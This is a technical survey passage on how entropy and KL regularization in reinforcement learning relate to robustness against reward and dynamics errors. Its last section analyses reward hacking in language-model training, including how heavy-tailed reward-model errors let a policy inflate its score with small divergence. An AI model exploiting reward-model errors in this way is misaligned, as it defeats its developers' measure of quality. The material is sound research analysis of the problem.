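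The subtracted constant can affect the policy if runs differ in length. Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that build molecules or protein sequences piece by piece. Suppose such an agent can stop now with a DNA sequence whose reward is 10, or add ten more letters, each chosen from four, and end with a reward of 0. With τ = 1 and a plain entropy bonus, continuing has a value of 10 log 4 = 13.9, so the agent stops only about 2 percent of the time. With a KL penalty from the uniform policy, continuing has a value of 0 and the agent almost always stops. The plain bonus amounts to assuming that the proxy reward underrates sequences more the longer they are.

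Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, include both the normalization and a budget ε for the adversary. In a single decision, their constraint is

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau}\Big) \le \varepsilon.$$

A positive budget lets the adversary lower every reward by a further ε. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case reward in the bandit is 1.520 on both arms. The best policy does not change, because every policy loses the same amount. An entropy bonus therefore determines the shape of the set through τ but not its budget, and one trained policy is optimal for all budgets. The worst-case reward that Ashlag and colleagues list for action entropy omits the normalization. At zero budget it would give 2.313 in the bandit, while their formula for the robust return gives 1.620.

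### Decisions over many steps

Altering rewards does not change how often a given policy visits each state. The single-decision result therefore applies in every state separately, and the results add up with the discounted visits as weights. For every policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big] = \min_{\tilde r\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

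where U imposes the constraint in each state. This set is rectangular and does not depend on the policy. Altered dynamics do change the visits, so the argument does not carry over to them.

Eysenbach and Levine proved a version for finite runs in 2021, as their Theorem 4.1, with one pooled constraint instead of a separate one in each state. For τ = 1 and a finite number of actions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log\sum_a e^{r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

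The set now depends on the policy, because the average is over the states that the policy visits. The adversary can make a large change in one state and compensate in another, but this does not lower the minimum, because lowering all the rewards in a state by c uses as much of the budget as it takes off the return. According to the theorem, the worst-case return equals the regularized return for some positive ε. By the shifting argument above, the two are equal only at ε = 0, and a positive budget lowers the worst case by ε. Since this difference is the same for every policy, the maximum-entropy policy is still the robust one.

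Jiralerspong and colleagues extended the per-state result to any convex regularizer Ω. If Ω* is the convex conjugate of Ω, the matching set contains every altered reward r̃ with Ω*(r − r̃) ≤ 0 in each state. Their proof holds for every policy, including suboptimal ones. It relies on the property used above, that lowering every reward by c raises the conjugate by c because action probabilities sum to one.

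### Why the agent becomes indifferent

In the bandit, the worst-case reward is the same on both arms. If the adversary chose first and left one arm better, the agent would play that arm. The adversary therefore sets both rewards to 1.620, the lowest equal value its constraint allows. Every policy then earns 1.620, but if the agent plays arm 1 with any probability other than 0.731, the adversary can push its return below 1.620 by making the rewards unequal. With the probability at 0.731 and both rewards at 1.620, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium.

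The adversary can go first in this problem, although the same step broke the recursion for static CVaR. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that the order does not matter for any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Their theorem covers entropy bonuses, penalties for departing from an expert's behaviour, and objectives with no reward at all.

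Husain and colleagues also showed that the regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. They call this striking, but for an entropy bonus it is a weak property, because every policy is optimal for that reward. If V(s) is the best regularized value from state s, the worst-case reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

When these rewards add up along a trajectory, every V after the first cancels on average, so any policy that starts in s earns V(s). Adding a reward of this form, known as potential-based shaping, to another reward leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to shrink the uncertainty set, by giving the adversary one representative of each group of rewards that differ only by shaping.

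Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the levelling in a grid world where picking up a pill gives a reward of 5 and stepping into water gives a reward of -1. In the cell to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water, until all moves are equally good. They also treat Tsallis entropy, a variant under which the best policy can give some actions zero probability. Levelling then applies only to the actions the agent uses, and the others can be worse.

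### What the temperature does

The left-hand side of Ashlag and colleagues' constraint is the entropic risk of the cut in reward, r − r̃, under a uniform nominal distribution over actions, with risk parameter θ = 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, the constraint roughly limits the largest cut to ε. At a high temperature, it roughly limits the average cut, so the adversary can greatly reduce the reward for one action if it raises the others enough. Entropic risk increases with θ, so a higher temperature always gives the adversary a larger set of rewards to choose from.

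For the bandit with zero budget, the results are:

| Temperature | Probability of arm 1 | Largest possible cut to one arm | Worst-case return of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.07 | 1.931 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.69 | 1.620 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.93 | 1.512 |

The largest cut is τ log 2, and the adversary can only approach it by raising the other arm's reward without limit. At τ = 10 the agent chooses each arm with almost equal probability. It is protected against changes several times larger than the rewards themselves, but its guaranteed return is barely above the 1.5 it would earn by choosing each arm half the time.

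### Action entropy and state entropy

A designer can also reward an agent for spreading its time over many states. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, out of S states in total. Ashlag and colleagues applied the same duality to d. In their Theorem 3.1, adding τH(d) to the average reward per step gives, after normalization, a worst case over altered rewards:

$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}_{d,\pi}[\tilde r] = \mathbb{E}_{d,\pi}[r] + \tau\big(H(d)-\log S\big) - \varepsilon.$$

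Their set limits the change in the average reward that the policy collects in each state, so it depends on the policy. An adversary that must change all rewards in a state by the same amount reaches the same minimum, but its set is the same for every policy. At zero budget, its best choice is to lower the rewards in state s by τ log(S d(s)), which reduces them where the agent spends more than an equal share of its time and raises them everywhere else. Their Theorem 3.2 proves that the dependence on temperature described above for actions also holds for this set.

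The worst-case reward for action entropy depends only on the action probabilities in the current state, so Ashlag and colleagues describe this adversary as locally informed. They describe the adversary for state entropy as globally informed because the worst-case reward then depends on where the agent goes overall.

For example, a robot at a junction can take either of two corridors, each ten cells long. Every cell offers only one action, and the left corridor gives 0.1 more reward per cell. With action entropy and τ = 1, the only decision is at the junction, where going left yields 1 more reward in total. This is the bandit problem again, so the robot goes left with probability 0.731. Inside the corridors, the constraint allows no reward cuts, because each state has no other action to trade off against. At zero budget, an action-entropy bonus therefore provides no protection against an overestimated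 reward in the left corridor.

With state entropy and the same temperature, the robot goes left with probability 0.525. The choice of corridor determines where it spends ten of its eleven steps, so the incentive to vary that choice is ten times as strong. By cutting the reward in every state on the route, the adversary can reduce the reward of a robot that always goes left by up to 0.65 per step, but it can reduce the reward of the robot that divides its time almost equally between the corridors by only about 0.02 per step.

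State entropy is harder to measure than action entropy because the agent knows its own action probabilities but has to estimate from simulated runs how often it visits each state. With the nearest-neighbour method that Ashlag and colleagues analyse, the error shrinks like n^(−1/D) for n runs and D state dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many runs, compared with four times as many for action entropy. In practice, Ashlag and colleagues reduce D by measuring entropy over selected features of the state.

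### Errors that fit the set and errors that do not

To cut the favoured arm's reward by 0.5, the adversary in the bandit has to raise the other arm's by at least 1.05. Real errors in a reward function seldom include such compensation. Suppose the designer has overestimated arm 1, which actually yields 1.5, while arm 2 yields 1 as expected. Covering this error requires a budget of 0.28, which lowers the guarantee from 1.620 to 1.339. The randomized policy earns 1.366, so the guarantee holds, but always playing arm 1 earns 1.5. Randomizing beats that policy only if the error makes arm 2 the better arm.

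Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derive the regularizer from a given uncertainty set, which shows when randomness is useful. If the reward of each action may be wrong by up to c, independently of the others, the adversary lowers every reward by c whatever the policy, so the regularizer is a constant. Ordinary training then already gives the robust policy, and an entropy bonus makes it worse. Randomizing helps when the adversary has to choose which actions' rewards to lower.

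A reward that leaves out the walking robot's power consumption overstates the true reward of energetic actions in every state and understates none. A budget as large as the greatest overstatement per step covers the error, but the bonus treats all actions alike and does not steer the robot towards those that use less power. The error also couples the states, since the same omission affects all of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies reward errors that are coupled across states and places them outside the existing equivalences with regularization. Husain and colleagues' theorem does permit coupling, as state entropy shows, but the penalty for an arbitrary coupled set may be no easier to compute than the adversary's best response.

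Policy-dependent sets also make it harder to check whether a specific error is covered. Under Eysenbach and Levine's pooled constraint, a large overestimate in one state may be within the budget for a policy that rarely visits that state but exceed it for one that visits often. The per-state version avoids this problem, but with a budget of zero it covers a reduction in one action's reward only if another action's reward in the same state increases.

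The guarantee also applies only to the randomized policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) observe that many studies train with an entropy bonus and then evaluate the corresponding deterministic policy. In the bandit, the deterministic policy always plays arm 1, which reduces the worst-case return from 1.620 to 1.307.

Showing that the bonus helps with actual reward errors requires tests in which the true reward differs from the training reward. Jiralerspong and colleagues motivate their method by the gap between a proxy and the property a laboratory would measure. But in their three protein and RNA design tasks, they score the results with the same proxy they used in training, so those tests do not measure robustness to that gap.

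Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper also shows that a random policy can be optimal without an adversary. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and an agent repeats one fixed policy until it finds the cookie. If the agent always opens the left jar, it will never find a cookie in the right one. The agent minimizes the expected number of attempts, at 1.8, by choosing each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, which means opening the left jar two times out of three. Maximum-entropy training produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. Randomness helps here because the agent has no memory. An agent that remembered which jar it had opened could try the left jar first and then the right, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average.

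## Entropy bonuses and worst-case dynamics

An agent that trains with an entropy bonus on a suitably transformed reward is guaranteed a minimum return in a range of environments with different dynamics. This lower bound is weaker than the exact link between an entropy bonus and worst-case rewards, which does not extend to changed dynamics because they also change how often the agent visits each state.

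### Turning changed dynamics into changed rewards

The bound is Theorem 4.2 of the 2021 paper by Eysenbach and Levine. It applies to runs of T steps without discounting, at a temperature of 1. Every reward must be positive, and the entropy of the next state must be finite. The designer wants a high return on the reward r, but the agent trains on a different reward:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + H(P(\cdot\mid s,a)).$$

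The last term is the entropy of the next state under the nominal dynamics P. To measure how far altered dynamics P̃ are from P in state s, Eysenbach and Levine use

$$D(s) = \log\sum_{a}\sum_{s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

This is large when P̃ makes a likely transition rare. The uncertainty set U(π) contains all dynamics for which the sum of D over a run, averaged over the runs of policy π in the nominal model, is at most a budget ε. Let J(π; P, r) be the expected sum of rewards and action entropies over a run. According to the theorem, there is a budget larger than the policy's entropy for which

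$$\min_{\tilde P\in U(\pi)} J(\pi;\tilde P,r)\ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;P,\bar r)+\log T\big).$$

The proof starts from the logarithm of the expected return under P̃. Importance weighting rewrites this return as an average over nominal runs, in which each run counts in proportion to how much likelier P̃ makes it. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and applying this inequality twice gives

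$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\frac{1}{T}\log r+\log\frac{\tilde P}{P}\Big)\Big]+\log T.$$

The right-hand side contains only nominal runs, and the adversary's influence appears as an extra reward, log(P̃/P). The duality between entropy and altered rewards therefore applies again, this time to pairs of an action and a next state. In each state, the extra reward averages at least the entropy of the pair minus D(s). The entropy of the pair is the policy's entropy plus the average entropy of the next state, and these give the two entropy terms in the theorem.

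Summing over the run and using the budget gives a lower bound on the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r\Big]\ \ge\ T\exp\big(J(\pi;P,\bar r)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Eysenbach and Levine print the bound without the −ε, which makes it false. Suppose a run has one step, the reward is always 1, there are two actions and two equally likely next states, and the policy is uniform. The printed right-hand side is exp(log 2 + log 2) = 4, but the left-hand side is 1 + log 2 = 1.69 whatever the dynamics. The error arises when the proof replaces the constraint with a penalty, which preserves the worst-case model but shifts its value by ε. With the −ε and a budget of log 4, the right-hand side is 1, which is the true return. Since ε is the same for every policy, maximum-entropy training on r̄ still maximizes a lower bound for any fixed budget.

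### The logarithm and the entropy

The proof also contains a simpler guarantee that involves no entropy. Stopping before the duality step gives, for the total reward R of a run,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[R]\ \ge\ \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\log R]-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde P)\big),$$

where the divergence is between distributions over whole runs. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its return therefore has some protection against changed dynamics without any bonus. Entropy comes in only because D pools all the actions in a state, so the adversary can spend most of its budget on the action that the agent prefers.

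For example, suppose a robot earns 10 for crossing a doorstep and 1 if it falls. It falls with probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.3 on the real floor, where its expected reward is 7.3. The guarantee without entropy is 7.07. The corrected theorem, with a budget just large enough to cover the real floor, gives 6.79 if the robot has only one way to step. If it can lead with either foot, with identical results, and leads with the left foot with probability 0.731, the guarantee loosens to 6.08, although the expected reward is still 7.3.

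The KL divergence here takes the nominal model as its first argument, the reverse of the order in entropic risk. It is infinite if the adversary rules out something the simulator allows, but finite if the adversary adds something new. This guarantee therefore covers a slip that never happens in the simulator, which reweighting simulated outcomes cannot produce. If a simulated robot always crosses and earns 10, but the real one slips in 20 percent of runs, the bound is 8, because 80 percent of runs go as they did in the simulator and the rest cannot subtract anything when rewards are positive. If each of ten steps has a 20 percent chance of a slip, the bound is only 1.07.

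### Does the set contain the nominal model?

A user would expect an uncertainty set to include at least the simulator. The following check is not from Eysenbach and Levine. Suppose each of n actions can lead to any of m next states. If P̃ equals P, every ratio in D is 1, so D is log(nm) in each state and including the simulator requires a budget of T log(nm).

Lemma 4.3 of their paper gives the budget as T times the sum of the policy's average entropy, H, and the average entropy of the next state under the worst-case dynamics. The optimality condition in its proof makes all m next states equally likely under those dynamics, so the next-state entropy is log m and the budget is T(log m + H). The set contains the nominal model only if H reaches log n, which requires a policy that is uniform over the n actions. Even then, the model lies on the set's boundary.

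In the doorstep example, with two feet to lead with and two outcomes, the nominal fall probability of 0.1 gives D = log 4 = 1.386. D is smallest when the altered probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the nominal ones, which gives a fall probability of 0.25 and D = 1.163. If the robot leads with its left foot with probability 0.731, the budget is 1.275. Assuming that the fall probability is the same for both feet, the set then contains fall probabilities from about 0.13 to 0.42, which excludes the nominal 0.1. If the robot leads with one foot more than about 82 percent of the time, the budget is below 1.163 and the set is empty.

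Eysenbach and Levine use the lemma, which shows that the budget is at least the policy's entropy, to argue that the theorem is not vacuous. The bound is not enough to show this, because every possible P̃ has a D of at least log n, and the policy's entropy is at most log n.

A designer can avoid the problem by using the corrected bound with a budget of at least T log(nm), but the guarantee can then become very weak over long runs. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is 1 at every step, so 100 steps always return 100. If there are two actions and the policy takes one of them with probability 0.731, a budget large enough to include the nominal model gives a guarantee of 0.0015, about 66,000 times smaller than the actual return.

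Eysenbach and Levine's own example has the same feature. The state and the action are numbers between −10 and 10, and the next state is As + Ba plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary increases the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by β. By their calculation, it stays within the budget for one step if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2+\log(8\sqrt{\pi})+\log 20\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

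The constants add up to about 5.65 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, so the adversary uses that much of its budget before it shifts the mean at all. Redoing the Gaussian integral gives about 4.61 nats instead. Leaving the dynamics unchanged uses more than either figure, log(20 × 20) or about 5.99 nats. With the recalculated constant, a budget of 5 nats per step covers the noisier model with a shift of up to about 0.89, but not the simulator.

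Eysenbach and Levine note that the penalty would be infinite if the adversary left the variance unchanged. A steady push with no extra noise is therefore among the changes this set handles worst, whereas the adversary behind entropic risk can add such a push for a moderate penalty in linear systems.

### The reward that the guarantee protects

Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust for the reward it is trained on, r̄. The guarantee applies to a different reward, r. They also stress that robustness requires a relatively large temperature.

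The factor 1/T in r̄ helps explain why. The objective averages the log rewards over the run but sums the entropies, so entropy has T times the weight it would have if the agent trained on log r at temperature 1. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms with rewards of 2 and 1. With one step per run, training on r̄ gives a policy that plays the better arm two thirds of the time. With 100 steps, the policy plays that arm only 50.2 percent of the time.

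The theorem can also be read in the other direction, starting from an ordinary reward g and a temperature τ. If the dynamics are equally noisy everywhere, the guarantee applies to a reward proportional to exp(Tg/τ). With T = 100 and τ = 1, a step that is better by 0.1 counts about 22,000 times as much, so the best few steps dominate the return that the guarantee covers. At low temperatures, the guarantee is therefore for a return that few designers would care about. With τ = 100, the reward it covers is proportional to exp(g), which is much closer to what the designer specified.

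The requirement that rewards be positive is also a drawback. A robot that loses points for falling needs a constant added to all its rewards. In runs of fixed length, this would not affect ordinary training, but it does here because the logarithm shrinks differences between large rewards. In the one-step problem, adding 10 to both arms' rewards reduces the probability of choosing the better arm from 0.67 to 0.52.

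The next-state entropy in r̄ rewards the agent for going where the dynamics are noisy. Eysenbach and Levine reason that such states should be harder for an adversary to exploit. In the earlier choice between a gusty yard and a corridor that the simulator treats as deterministic, this term favours the yard, whereas CVaR favoured the corridor. Neither preference depends on how well the designer knows the two places. If the noise is the same everywhere, the term is constant and standard maximum-entropy training needs no correction for it. Otherwise, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge, the designer needs a good model of the dynamics to compute it.

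They add that their set differs from the KL and H-infinity sets of earlier work, and that the policy may not be robust to those sets. A corollary extends the theorem to joint changes in rewards and dynamics, but it adds little protection because it uses their original reward set without the normalization.

### Why the link cannot be exact

Ashlag and colleagues proved that no sharper analysis can turn this kind of bound into an equality. Their Theorem 4.1 considers any penalty or bonus Ω(π, P) that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, and any uncertainty set that depends on the same two things. Unless Ω is always zero, the equation

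$$\min_{\tilde P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde P}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[r]+\Omega(\pi,P)$$

cannot hold for every reward function. The proof takes a reward that equals a constant c in every state. The agent then earns c under any dynamics, so the equation becomes c = c + Ω(π, P), and Ω must be zero.

An entropy bonus fails this test because it changes the score of some policies even when their return is certain, whether or not the designer subtracts log n. Entropic risk and CVaR pass because they leave a certain return unchanged.

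The theorem is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's result, which is an inequality. With a constant reward, the corrected bound is at or below the true return for every model in the set, and equals it only in special cases such as the one-step problem above. The printed bound fails for the kind of reward that Ashlag and colleagues use in their proof.

Their theorem concerns the values of the two objectives, so it leaves open whether an entropy-regularized policy is also optimal for some robust objective. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, such a policy usually isn't optimal, because some deterministic policy is, and an entropy bonus always makes the agent randomize.

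Ashlag and colleagues also derived a lower bound of their own, for state entropy. Let d(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s under the nominal dynamics, d̃(s) its share under the altered ones, and S the number of states. Their Theorem 3.3 covers all dynamics for which

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\tau}\Big)\le\varepsilon,$$

and guarantees an average reward of at least

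$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log r]+\tau(H(d)-\log S)-\varepsilon\big).$$

This version keeps the −ε, and its set contains the nominal model at any budget because equal shares make the left-hand side of the constraint zero. With τ = 1 and a budget of zero, the robot that chooses between two ten-cell corridors is guaranteed 52 percent of its geometric mean reward in the simulator if it always goes left, and 98 percent if it divides its time equally between the corridors.

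Adding action entropy at the same temperature leaves the set unchanged but lowers the guarantee unless the policy is uniform. Ashlag and colleagues do not conclude that action entropy is useless, because it often helped in their experiments and they do not claim that their bound is tight.

### Entropy and rare disasters

An entropy bonus can also make rare disasters more likely. Ashlag and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that for any temperature, any CVaR level strictly between 0 and 1 and any amount M, there is a problem in which the entropy-regularized policy's CVaR is M lower than the ordinary optimal policy's.

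The construction offers a safe action and a gamble with almost the same expected return. For example, the safe action might return 10 and the gamble −1,000 with probability 0.1 and about 122 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. An agent trained without the entropy bonus always chooses the safe action. With the bonus at τ = 1, the agent gambles 49.75 percent of the time, since the bonus doesn't account for how widely the returns vary. Its CVaR at level 0.05 is about −995, compared with 10 without the bonus. Making the bad outcome worse and the good one better, while keeping the average the same, widens this CVaR gap without limit.

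Part of this harm comes from the agent's own randomization, which an adversary over dynamics cannot control, but the rest is large. An adversary with the matching budget of 20 can make the gamble's bad outcome certain, which lowers the entropy-regularized agent's expected return to about −492, while the ordinary agent's stays at 10.

The example depends on the ordinary agent preferring the safe action. If the gamble's average were 10.01, the ordinary agent would always gamble, while the regularized agent would gamble about half the time. The CVaR at level 0.2 would then be about −439 for the ordinary agent and −244 for the regularized one. Entropy therefore does not consistently increase or reduce exposure to disasters, and a designer worried about disasters needs an objective that accounts for the spread of returns.

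### Penalties that depend on the value function

To match a worst case over dynamics, a penalty has to reflect how much the agent would lose by reaching one state instead of another, which can be read from the value function. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) gives such a penalty for uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state. Theorem 4.1 shows that, for any policy, the robust value is exactly equivalent to a regularized one.

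The penalty has a simple formula when the adversary can change the rewards in each state by a vector of length at most δ_r, and the transition probabilities by a vector of length at most δ_P. The robust value v of a policy then satisfies

$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big)-\|\pi_s\|\big(\delta_r+\gamma\,\delta_P\|v\|\big).$$

Here π_s is the list of action probabilities in state s, v is the list of values in all states, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The length of π_s is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√n for a uniform one over n actions, so the penalty favors randomizing, as an entropy bonus does. The new factor ‖v‖ appears because a change in transition probabilities affects the return through the values of the next states, and the most harmful change of a given size points directly against those values. Derman and colleagues call the resulting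 problems twice regularized because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function.

In this form, however, the penalty fails the constant-reward test. In an example with two states, one action, a constant reward of 1, γ = 0.9, δ_P = 0.05 and no uncertainty about rewards, the return is 10 under any dynamics, but the formula gives 6.11. This happens because the uncertainty set does not require the altered probabilities to sum to one, so the adversary can lower the return by making them sum to less. Requiring the changes to sum to zero replaces ‖v‖ with the norm of v after its mean is subtracted from each entry. The penalty is then zero when all states have equal value, and it is exact as long as no altered probability would be negative. The general theorem is not affected, because it applies to whatever set the designer specifies.

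The simple formula also restricts how large the errors can be. Derman and colleagues require δ_P to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), along with a further condition on the nominal dynamics, to ensure that repeated updates converge. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the limit is about 0.001. Raising a fall probability from 0.1 to 0.3 is a change of length 0.28, well above that limit. Other norms weaken or remove the limit's dependence on the number of states, but not on γ. If the robust Bellman equation allows only valid probabilities, its updates converge for rectangular sets of any size.

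On a 5 by 5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds when a solver computed each worst case numerically. The penalty is faster because it uses a formula for the adversary's best response, derived in advance, so it works only for uncertainty sets where such a formula is known. In large problems, ‖v‖ is also hard to compute because it involves every state. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to estimate it and a version of Q-learning that provably converges when the states fit in a table.

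A designer can also keep the entropy bonus and add an adversary for the dynamics. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, took this route because entropy-regularized policies are sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. If the adversary chooses independently for each state and action, the best value satisfies

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')\Big]\Big).$$

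Mai and Jaillet proved that the solution is optimal and that the order in which the agent and the adversary choose does not matter. The entropy bonus is equivalent to altering the rewards in each state separately, whatever the dynamics, so this objective is an exact worst case over rewards and dynamics together. But the Bellman equation again contains the minimum, so the method is no longer a surrogate for an adversary over dynamics.

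### Bounds in continuous time

In the bounds for discrete steps, the guarantee depends on how often the agent acts. In the example with a constant reward, including the nominal model reduced the guarantee by a factor of 66,000 over 100 decisions. If the agent makes 200 decisions in the same period on the same task, with the same action probabilities, the factor is squared.

*Entropy Regularization Improves Policy Robustness in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Acero and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound for continuous-time Markov decision processes, in which the agent's actions influence the rates at which the state changes. The test cases are queues and market making. The bound does not vary with how often the agent acts, and it covers simultaneous changes in rewards and transitions within the sets that the entropy bonus induces. The earlier results include a term for the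 entropy of the state distribution, which Cao and colleagues describe as intractable. The new bound has no such term, so the designer does not have to estimate it.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the sets grow as the bonus gets stronger, which they take to justify the observation that more entropy improves robustness. With a larger set, the guarantee covers more environments, but the guaranteed return can still fall, as it did for the two-armed bandit at high temperatures. The result is still a lower bound. Ashlag and colleagues' argument carries over to continuous time, because a constant reward gives the same discounted return however fast the state changes.

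## The KL penalty in language-model training and errors of the reward model

The most widespread use of such a penalty is in training language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, fit a reward model that turns these preferences into scores, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The scores only approximate what people want, so training can favor bad responses that score well, a failure called reward hacking. Each action adds a token to the text, so the dynamics are known exactly and, apart from differences in the prompts, all model error is in the reward.

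To limit reward hacking, developers penalize divergence from the model they started with, π₀. For a response y to a prompt x, the language model maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where β is the temperature. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score usually arrives at the end of the response, while each token carries a penalty of β times the log of the ratio between its new and starting probabilities.

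### Which errors the penalty covers

The optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the starting model towards high scores:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The matching adversary is the one that Brekelmans and colleagues describe for policy regularizers, with the starting model as the reference policy. The penalized score of any policy equals its lowest expected reward over all altered rewards r′ that satisfy

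$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{(r(x,y)-r'(x,y))/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

The worst-case reward for the current policy is r − β log(π/π₀), which is the reward model's score minus the token penalties. The training algorithm already computes this quantity.

No single term of this average can exceed 1, so if the starting model gives a response with probability p, the set allows the reward model to overrate it by at most β ln(1/p), which is 4.6β when p is 0.01. The same limit applies to a group of responses with total probability p that share an error. For example, if a tenth of the starting model's responses are flattering and the reward model overrates them all by the same amount, that amount is at most 2.3β. For a single response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the limit is 69β.

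The limit is also roughly the point beyond which the optimal policy uses a reward hack more than half the time. Suppose a trick has a starting probability of 0.01 and all other responses get the same, lower score. If the trick scores 2β higher, the optimal policy uses it 7 percent of the time. At 4.6β the policy uses it half the time, and at 10β almost always.

As with the two-armed bandit, the adversary can approach the limit for one response only by raising the rewards of the others. If the reward model scores everything else correctly, covering an overrating of β ln(1/p) takes an extra budget of just under β ln 2, or 0.69β. More generally, if r* is the true reward, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, for every policy,

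$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-r^*)/\beta}\big].$$

Developers can estimate the first two terms on the right during training. The last term depends only on the reward model's errors on the starting model's responses, which are unknown. If these errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the last term is σ²/(2β). With the β that gives the tightest bound, a policy at a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K) from errors, which is 8σ at 32 nats.

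The choice of reference model matters too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, compares keeping β fixed, lowering β during training, and periodically resetting the reference model to the current model. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and the resets worked better still. If every stage of training converges, lowering β and resetting the reference model have the same optimal policy, so different adversaries cannot explain the gap between them. The paper attributes the gap to the resets keeping the policy near regions where the reward model had already worked well.

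### Heavy-tailed errors

If the reward model's overratings are heavy-tailed, the last term of the guarantee is infinite for every β, so the guarantee gives no finite bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the failure can occur. They showed in Theorem 1 that, for a heavy-tailed score, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model. The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to about c/t, for some constant c. Since those scores are at least t, they add at least c to the average, while the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

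For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds about 15 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.001 percent adds the same amount but produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes it, so nearly all of the gain in score comes from the reward model's errors.

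Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case quality might improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy can then raise its score by making a rare hack more extreme while its other responses get worse. A bounded reward prevents this problem, but it can introduce a new error if the true stakes are unbounded, as with a trading agent's profits.

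For light-tailed errors, they state in Theorem 4 that true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero, if quality itself is light-tailed and unbounded. The theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, a condition they state elsewhere but omit from the printed theorem. Without this condition, the theorem is false. For example, if the error is always minus twice the quality, the score is minus the quality, and training makes responses worse. Requiring only that the errors average zero at every level of quality is not enough either. The guarantee above does not need independence, but it only limits how much of a high score can be error.

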